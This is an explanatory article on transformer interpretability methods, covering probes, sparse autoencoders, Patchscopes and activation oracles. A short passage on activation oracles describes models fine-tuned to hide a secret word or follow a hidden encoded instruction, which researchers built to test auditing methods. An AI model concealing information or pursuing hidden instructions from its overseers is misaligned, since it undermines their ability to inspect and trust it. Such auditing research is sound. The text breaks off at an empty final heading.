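# Reading Transformer Representations as Words: Which Interpretability Methods Find Vocabulary-Level Directions

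## What is a semantic direction in a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It reads text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Between input and output, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, one for each position in the text, and updates them layer by layer. Each list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found that some directions in this space carry meaning. These are called semantic directions. For example, moving a vector along one of them makes the predicted text more French, and moving it along another makes "queen" more likely than "king". Methods for finding semantic directions search different parts of the network, and some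 label the directions they find with words from the model's own vocabulary.

### One token's path through the model

Suppose a model has to predict the next word of "The pet that barks is a". It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, has about 32,000 tokens. Each token has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix, and that row becomes the starting vector at the token's position. To represent the order of the tokens, older models add a position vector at this point, while most newer ones bring in position later, inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

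The starting vector for the final "a" contains no information about pets or barking. Each layer adds information to the vector in two steps. First, the attention block compares the vector with those at earlier positions, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of information from them, which can carry information about "barks" to the position of "a". Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the activations of its neurons, multiplies these by a second matrix to return to the original width, and adds the result to the vector.

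Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of (Attn_k + MLP_k),

where h_0 is the starting vector and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the two blocks in layer k. The vector h_ℓ is the hidden state at that position, also called an activation. The running total that every layer takes as input and adds to is the residual stream. Its width runs from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The equation leaves out normalization, a rescaling step before each block. Apart from a scale factor that varies with the input, one can fold that step into the neighbouring matrices.

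After the last layer, the model normalizes the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each token's logit, or raw score, is the inner product of its row with the normalized state, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

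A word has one vector for its role as input and another for its role as output, and the unembedding matrix does not undo the embedding, despite its name. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, so a token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding matrix. The best such a model can do is approximate how often one token follows another, so the embedding of "Barack" should give a high score to "Obama" but not to "Barack".

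A model small enough to check by hand has two dimensions and three words. Suppose the final state is (2, 1).

| Word | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit for the state (2, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 0.47 |
| car | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.14 |

The logit for "cat" is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, which makes it the likeliest next word.

### Features as directions

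A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states. The inner product of a hidden state with this vector measures how much the state has of the property the direction represents. A feature is a direction together with its strength of activation, proposed as one unit of what the model represents.

Meaning in the residual stream, if it is there, can lie along any direction, so there is little reason to expect that reading the coordinates one by one will work. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust the matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates.

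The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a transformer represents features as directions in the space of its internal states. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the version in which each feature i has a direction W_i, and a state in which features are active with strengths x_1, x_2 and so on is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … Computing a feature's strength, such as working out whether a text concerns dogs, may take many nonlinear steps, and only the last step, from the strengths to the state, is linear. The paper's main argument for expecting this is that most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it up with a single inner product. Otherwise, the network would need extra layers to do so.

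Researchers disagree about how much of a model works this way. The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature is a direction, and the weak version is that some are. Counterexamples have weakened the case for the strong version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists several, including a finding that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and has no single direction running from Monday to Sunday. These counterexamples don't rule out the weak version, but it is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

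The answer can also depend on how a researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the hidden state by inner product, distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer when the researchers defined the feature as "my stone" versus "your stone" instead. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

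A word direction is a direction, at any layer, that is tied to one token of the vocabulary. At the final layer, the unembedding matrix supplies one for each token by construction, and the token's score is the inner product of the hidden state with that direction. Finding these directions doesn't require the linear representation hypothesis. Earlier layers have no such list, so looking for a "dog" direction in the middle of the network means assuming that the model represents something about dogs along a fixed direction there. The hypothesis makes that search reasonable.

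### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent many more than d features by using directions that are not all perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to represent five features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon. Packing features this way causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the inner product with a neighbouring direction is also nonzero. If features are rarely active together, these errors seldom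 add up, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out small ones.

High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features than the pentagon suggests, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most k of m features are active at once, and a single inner product must read each feature to within a small error, then on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and nearly that many are necessary. The requirement therefore grows only logarithmically with the total number of features but quadratically with the number active at once. Allowing a nonlinear procedure to read the features lowers the requirement to about k log(m/k).

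These results show that training can produce superposition in small networks. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can also happen when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

Word directions have to overlap whether or not the hypothesis is true. LLaMA-2 7B has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so its unembedding rows cannot all be perpendicular to one another. The same is true of the toy model, which has three words in two dimensions. The inner product of "cat" with "dog" is 0.8 and with "car" is 0.6, so a state of (1, 0), which points along "dog", still gives "cat" a score of 0.8. Some of this overlap is presumably useful, because "dog" and "cat" appear in similar contexts. But the overlap also means a high score for a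 word is weak evidence that the state contains anything specific to that word.

### What points a state that way, and what follows when it does

"The dog direction" can mean the direction in which hidden states point when the text relates to dogs (the input sense) or the direction that makes the model more likely to produce "dog" (the output sense). Lee and colleagues draw a similar distinction between how a representation is formed and how it is used, and criticize the literature for often conflating the two. A probe that detects dogs in the hidden state shows that the information is present, but it takes an intervention to determine whether later layers use it.

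The two senses can refer to different vectors, since the vector that puts a feature into a state need not be the one that reads it out cleanly. Suppose a layer adds (1, 0) to the state for one feature and (0.8, 0.6) for another. An inner product with (1, 0) then picks up some of the second feature as well. An inner product with (1, −4/3) responds only to the first feature, because (1, −4/3) is perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6). Garg and colleagues build this distinction into their definitions.

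*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the fullest account of how the senses relate. It analyzes the last layer, where the probability of a word y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Here γ(y) is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, and λ(x) is the final hidden state. Park, Choe and Veitch call λ(x) an embedding, but it is not a row of the embedding matrix.

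On the output side, they start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as king/queen and man/woman. If the differences γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") are parallel, their common direction is the concept's *unembedding representation*. This direction measures the concept because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal the inner product of the state with γ("queen") − γ("king"). If all such differences are parallel, the same direction gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a scale factor. In the toy model, "cat" minus "dog" is (−0.2, 0.6), and its inner product with the state (2, 1) is 0.2, which is the gap between the two logits.

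On the input side, Park and colleagues take pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", that change the odds of the target concept but not of any concept that can vary independently of it. The common direction of the differences between the final states is the concept's *embedding representation*, which is used for intervening. They prove that adding it to a state raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of, for example, a French word over its English equivalent.

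Relating the two directions, or even measuring how similar two word directions are, requires an inner product between word directions, and they found that training does not determine which one to use. If we double the second coordinate of every word in the toy model and halve the second coordinate of every state, the vectors for "dog", "cat" and "car" become (1, 0), (0.8, 1.2) and (0, 2), and the state becomes (2, 0.5). The logits are still 2.0, 2.2 and 1.0, but the angles have changed. "Cat" was closer to "dog" (a cosine of 0.8, against 0.6 for "car") and is now closer to "car" (0.83, against 0.55 for "dog"). Training adjusts the model only through its probabilities, which are the same in both versions, so the training objective gives no reason to prefer either set of angles.

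Park and colleagues propose to settle the matter with a *causal inner product*, one that makes any two concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely of each other, as gender and language can. Assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen words of the vocabulary, they arrive at the formula

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. Stretching the space as above does not change the result. The formula also unifies the two representations, since multiplying a concept's output direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives its input direction. It is not the only formula that meets their conditions, though. The conditions leave as many free parameters as there are dimensions, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest setting without a principle for doing so.

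They tested the account on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or lexical, such as singular to plural or country to capital. For 26 of the 27, the differences within word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. The direction from French to Spanish, computed from word pairs alone, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. When they converted the male-to-female direction into its input form and added it to the state after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

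Park and colleagues also reported that independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under their causal inner product, as the theory requires. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Lee and colleagues note that even random concepts are close to perpendicular in high dimensions. These objections weaken the support for the causal inner product more than they weaken the finding that word pairs share a direction.

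The theory covers only the last layer, which matters for reading hidden states as words because experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem. The theory also began with concepts that have a natural opposite, which "dog" lacks. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues (2025) extended it to properties such as being an animal and estimated representations for more than 900 of them, but the LessWrong critique also targets that paper.

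Later work has sharpened the distinction between the two senses. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe and a vector added to a state are different mathematical objects. Both are stored as d numbers, but they change differently when the space is described in new coordinates. In the toy model, adding the "cat" row to the state raises the logit of "car" from 1.0 to 1.6. In the stretched version, which makes the same predictions before the addition, the logit rises to 3.4. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to a state a type mismatch. In the open model Gemma-3-4B, they used a probe to push the next word from a plain verb ("maintain") towards its third-person form ("maintains"). Simple addition shifted some probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the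 way, while correcting for the mismatch moved it directly from one form to the other.

### Projection and decomposition

There are two ways to apply a set of word directions to a hidden state. Projection takes the inner product of the state with each direction, which ranks the words but does not reconstruct the state. Decomposition writes the state as a weighted sum of directions plus an explicit remainder.

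In the toy model, the logits 2.0, 2.2 and 1.0 are projections of the state onto the word directions. Using them as weights gives 2.0 × dog + 2.2 × cat + 1.0 × car = (3.76, 2.32), far from the state (2, 1), because the sum counts the overlap between the words more than once. The state equals exactly 2 × dog + 1 × car, which leaves out cat, the word with the highest logit. Most decomposition methods favor few active directions, and some also rule out negative weights, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) does in its formal version of the linear representation hypothesis.

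The methods also differ in where they get their evidence about a direction. Some collect the inputs that activate it. This is the usual way to label the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild hidden states from a few active directions. Others work on the hidden state itself, by training a system to describe it or by splitting it into parts. The rest use the effect on the output. For example, the logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of a middle layer.

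## What do the inputs that activate a direction reveal about it?

Linear probes, activating examples and sparse autoencoders all rely on texts that researchers run through the model. Researchers train a linear probe to find a direction for a concept they have already chosen. They use activating examples to work out which concept a known direction represents. Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidate directions at once, without researchers having to choose a concept or direction first.

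### Linear probes

To find a dog direction with a probe, a researcher collects texts, labels each one 1 if it is about dogs and 0 if it isn't, runs them through the model and saves the hidden state h from one layer, often at the last token. Logistic regression then finds the vector w and the number b for which the formula

probability that the text is about dogs = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

fits the labels best. If the formula also classifies new texts correctly, w is the probe's dog direction. For a property with many possible values, such as part of speech, the probe has one vector per value and turns the inner products into probabilities with a softmax. The unembedding matrix treats the final state in much the same way, except that its categories are tokens and a probe's categories are whatever the researcher chose.

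Researchers used probes heavily between 2016 and 2019 to test whether hidden states contain information about syntax, semantic roles or sentence length, as Barez and colleagues recount. But a flexible probe can score well by learning the task from the labels, with little help from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, for the part of speech of English words. They then created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags and using that tag wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe has to memorize each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

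A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Measuring selectivity can also change the conclusion about where a model stores something. Probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorizes.

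*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which replaces the classifier with a prompt to the model itself, questions the logic of control tasks. It reports 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That would make prompting the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper pointed the other way. The paper suggests that representations can contain random labels after all. This is plausible because a hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to, and in a control task the word determines the tag. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes than for proving that a probe reads something the model represents.

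Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

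A control task can only reveal shortcuts that its designer thought of. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text and ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. The probe responded most strongly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT samples in the training set were more likely to end in a period.

Even a probe without that flaw doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. Suppose the toy model had a third coordinate that was 1 after texts about dogs and 0 after all others, and that every row of the unembedding matrix had a 0 in that position. A probe would find the direction (0, 0, 1) and classify every text correctly, yet changing that coordinate could not affect any logit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe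 a network, which would include probes, and those that intervene on it.

### Activating examples

A researcher who has a direction but no concept for it, such as a single neuron's direction, can run many texts through the model and read the passages that activate it most strongly. Researchers first did this by hand, and around 2015 they found neurons in recurrent networks, an older architecture, that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Inspecting tens of thousands of directions by hand is impractical, so language models now write and test most of the descriptions.

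*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical procedure. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most and wrote a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to classify 100 new passages by whether they activated the feature. Half of them did, at varying strengths. The description's score is the share of passages classified correctly, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

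The original scoring method, which Bills and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2023, is more demanding. A model reads the description and simulates the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the simulated and real values. This takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use tests that need less. In *detection*, a model identifies which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, a model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

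Descriptions can be wrong, or right only for the kind of text they were based on. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified prompts about Italy almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

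A description's good score on new text shows that the activation correlates with some property of the input, but not what the model does with the activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single description of them scores well.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds hidden states from a few active directions, is an attempt to find directions that are easier to describe than neurons. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature,

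z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the state as

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the number of columns is the SAE's width. For Gemma-2-2B, whose states have 2,304 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues used a width of 73,728. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimize the average of

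‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z_1 + z_2 + …)

over a very large number of hidden states, 500 million in their case. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. With more features than dimensions, there are usually endless ways to rebuild a state exactly, and the penalty favors those with small total strength. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers can also train SAEs on other internal vectors, such as the outputs of attention and MLP blocks.

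In the toy model, suppose an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1), and no bias in its decoder. It could rebuild the state (2, 1) exactly by giving the first two features a strength of 1.25 each. But if α is 0.16, strengths of 1.2 are better, because they add only 0.008 to the reconstruction loss and save 0.016 in penalty. The result is

(2, 1) = 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.08, 0.04).

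This is a true decomposition, with (0.08, 0.04) as the remainder. *From What to How* (2025), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, also treats the remainder as an explicit error term.

The features have no names at first because the loss contains no labels or words. Each feature is just a numbered column, and researchers usually name it by looking at the examples that activate it.

The example also shows that the penalty shrinks strengths below their best values. Several newer designs avoid this. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps the k largest strengths for each state. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per state across a batch, so some states can have more active features than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves the strengths above it unchanged.

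SAEs can leave a sizeable share of the variance in a model's hidden states unexplained. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features on the open model Pythia-1.4B. These explained between 82% and 90% of the variance, depending on how many features could be active at once (from 40 to 320 on average).

In 1996, Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex. In 2023, two groups applied SAEs to small language models and found features for things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers then scaled SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and some hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model.

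The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend on the width and sparsity the researcher picks, so it doesn't produce a single correct list. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for the word "bank" that splits, in a wider SAE, into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Sparsity can also leave gaps in what a feature responds to. A feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific "short" feature has absorbed part of its direction, which lets the SAE use one active feature instead of two. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the features can be dead, meaning they almost never activate.

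### Do the features belong to the model?

An SAE shows that a sparse reconstruction of the hidden states exists for a given set of training texts, width and sparsity. The main dispute about the method is whether the parts of this reconstruction are units that the model itself uses.

An SAE can reconstruct states fairly well from the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial states, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, made each state from about 20 of them, and gave the SAEs exactly the right width and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3). When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all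 four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of the learning switched off. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The descriptions of its features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. It also did as well as the normal SAE when used to edit one fact about a city, such as its country, without disturbing others, such as its language. They conclude that doing well on the standard tests does not prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

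This result is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 still lets training determine 36% of each direction's squared length. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Learning the directions clearly helps, but SAEs that have barely learned any still score well on the tests. They present the result as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict against the method.

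In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead, replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the resulting hidden states and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, and scores dropped to near chance.

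The likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which token it received, and a description like "the word *lion*" is easy to confirm. Features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The fuzzing score misses this difference, though it was better at separating random from trained networks in smaller models. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they note that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly if that network preserves the sparse structure of language.

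Another test is to train the same SAE twice, changing only the random starting weights. If SAEs uncovered a model's own features, both runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features across runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With nine runs on the smaller Pythia 160M, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others, and some of these had clear, high-scoring descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activation space in a useful way but does not list the features the model really uses.

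Small SAEs are much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% agreement for an SAE with 15 features, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* has figures for several widths. The trend is clear even though the matching rules differ a little between studies.

| Study | Width of the SAE | Features shared between runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
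| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of SAEs on this point in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

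The unstable features spanned roughly the same region of the space in every run, so they were not pure noise either. Any two non-parallel axes can describe a plane, and different runs may produce different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen by generating artificial states from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. The researchers acknowledge this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

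Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which addresses part of Heap and colleagues' criticism. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the descriptions could still score well. Stable features are better candidates for something the model learned than features that only have a good description, but judging by the table, they may be a minority in very wide SAEs.

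SAEs could be useful even if their features are not unique. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. They trained one set of probes on the activations of selected SAE features and another directly on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. They expected the SAE probes to do better when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or noisy, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. On average, the SAE probes did not help in any of these conditions. They beat the baseline methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. Pooling each feature's activation over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use all tokens too.

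Defenders of SAEs usually reply that they are meant for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label. Barez and colleagues make this distinction, noting that a probe is the more direct tool when researchers already know which concept they want. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a perfect list of the model's features might improve probes only slightly. This reply seems fair, but the case for SAEs then depends on discoveries that simpler methods would have missed. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own study, simple probes could reproduce the apparent discoveries, including mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset.

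### Adding a vocabulary label

None of these methods uses the output vocabulary. The researcher chooses a probe's categories, activating examples are passages of input text, and the SAE's loss compares hidden states only with their reconstructions. An ordinary SAE never uses the unembedding matrix, though one could fit an SAE to the rows of that matrix instead.

Researchers often add a vocabulary label afterwards by taking the inner product of a feature's direction with every row of the unembedding matrix and listing the highest-scoring tokens. In the toy SAE, the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 for "dog", 0.96 for "cat" and 0.8 for "car", so its label would be "cat". This projection measures what the feature would add to the logits if no later layer changed it and normalization had no effect. The label can differ from the activating examples without either being wrong; for example,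 a feature that is active on "Barack" may well have "Obama" as its top token.

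## Can a hidden state be translated into sentences?

A list of top tokens doesn't show how the words relate to one another. "Even", "odd" and "reward" could come from a model that predicts a reward for even numbers or for odd ones. A sentence can distinguish the two, so several methods have a language model describe a hidden state in ordinary text. The model that writes the description is called the verbalizer, and the model whose state it describes is called the target. They are often two copies of the same model.

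### Patchscopes

The simplest method requires no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, copy a hidden state out of one prompt and into another that encourages the model to describe it. One of their examples looks at how Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales":

1. Run the model on the name and save the hidden state at the last token, "Wales", after some layer.
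2. Write a second prompt that lists three other subjects, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Run the model on the second prompt up to the same layer, and replace the state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish its computation and continue the text.

The second prompt sets up a pattern of subjects and descriptions, so the model continues by describing whatever "x" now stands for, though the result depends on the layer.

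| Layer of the saved state | Description (shortened) |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title of reigning queens and queens consort |
| 5 | Title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles |

In the first layers, the state seems to represent only Wales. By layer 6, attention has brought in enough of the earlier tokens to identify Diana. The state only has to identify her, because the model can recall details such as her dates and her husband's name in the layers after the copy. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the later layers can decode the information from the state.

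*SelfIE* (2024) describes a very similar method. The logit lens is a special case of the framework in which the state goes straight to the last layer.

To test Patchscopes on facts with known answers, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took states for subjects such as "United States" from Wikipedia sentences and copied them into prompts such as "The largest city in x". They tested 12 kinds of fact in the open model GPT-J and compared the results with those of linear probes. Patchscopes did significantly better on six kinds and significantly worse on one. It found a company's CEO 47.8% of the time, against 5.0% for the probe, but an object's general category only 54.8% of the time, against 65.6% for the probe.

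The scoring favored Patchscopes. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens after copying the state into *any* layer, so Patchscopes had one attempt per layer while the probe had a single guess. The probes also had little training data, since half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. The extra attempts made a large difference in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), which tested Patchscopes on Llama 3.1 8B with six kinds of fact. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.73 when a correct answer from any layer counted, but only from 0.06 to 0.16 when a state from layer 15 was copied into the first layer alone.

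### Activation oracles

Ordinary language models are not trained on hidden states inserted in place of words, so it makes sense to train one to interpret them. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about these states. For example, researchers instruct a chatbot to talk like a pirate, save its hidden states during a conversation, and train a second model to answer questions about the chatbot's tone from those states. They know the right answers because they wrote the instruction.

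Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million training examples. Besides questions about instructions, these included yes/no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive) and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved states. The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder per state. After an early layer, the oracle's own state h at each placeholder becomes

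h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where v is the saved state. The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as h, which lets the oracle accept states from different layers, or even differences between states.

Their hardest test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle, which was trained only on states from the original Gemma, named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier method that used the model's internal states, a technique based on the logit lens, named it 4% of the time. The gap was smaller (59% against 52%) on another task, in which a Llama model followed a hidden encoded instruction. Cywiński and colleagues, who created these test models, had also tried methods that don't use internal states, such as having the model continue a user message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best of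 these methods on two of three tasks.

An oracle nearly always gives an answer, even when that answer is a guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. Self-reported confidence was useless for all four oracles tested. If an auditor can list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one works best. Otherwise, the best measure is how often 20 sampled answers agree.

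Researchers also have few questions with known answers, because they can only write them about properties they already know how to determine. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the largest gains will probably come from a better training task that doesn't need known answers.

### Natural language autoencoders

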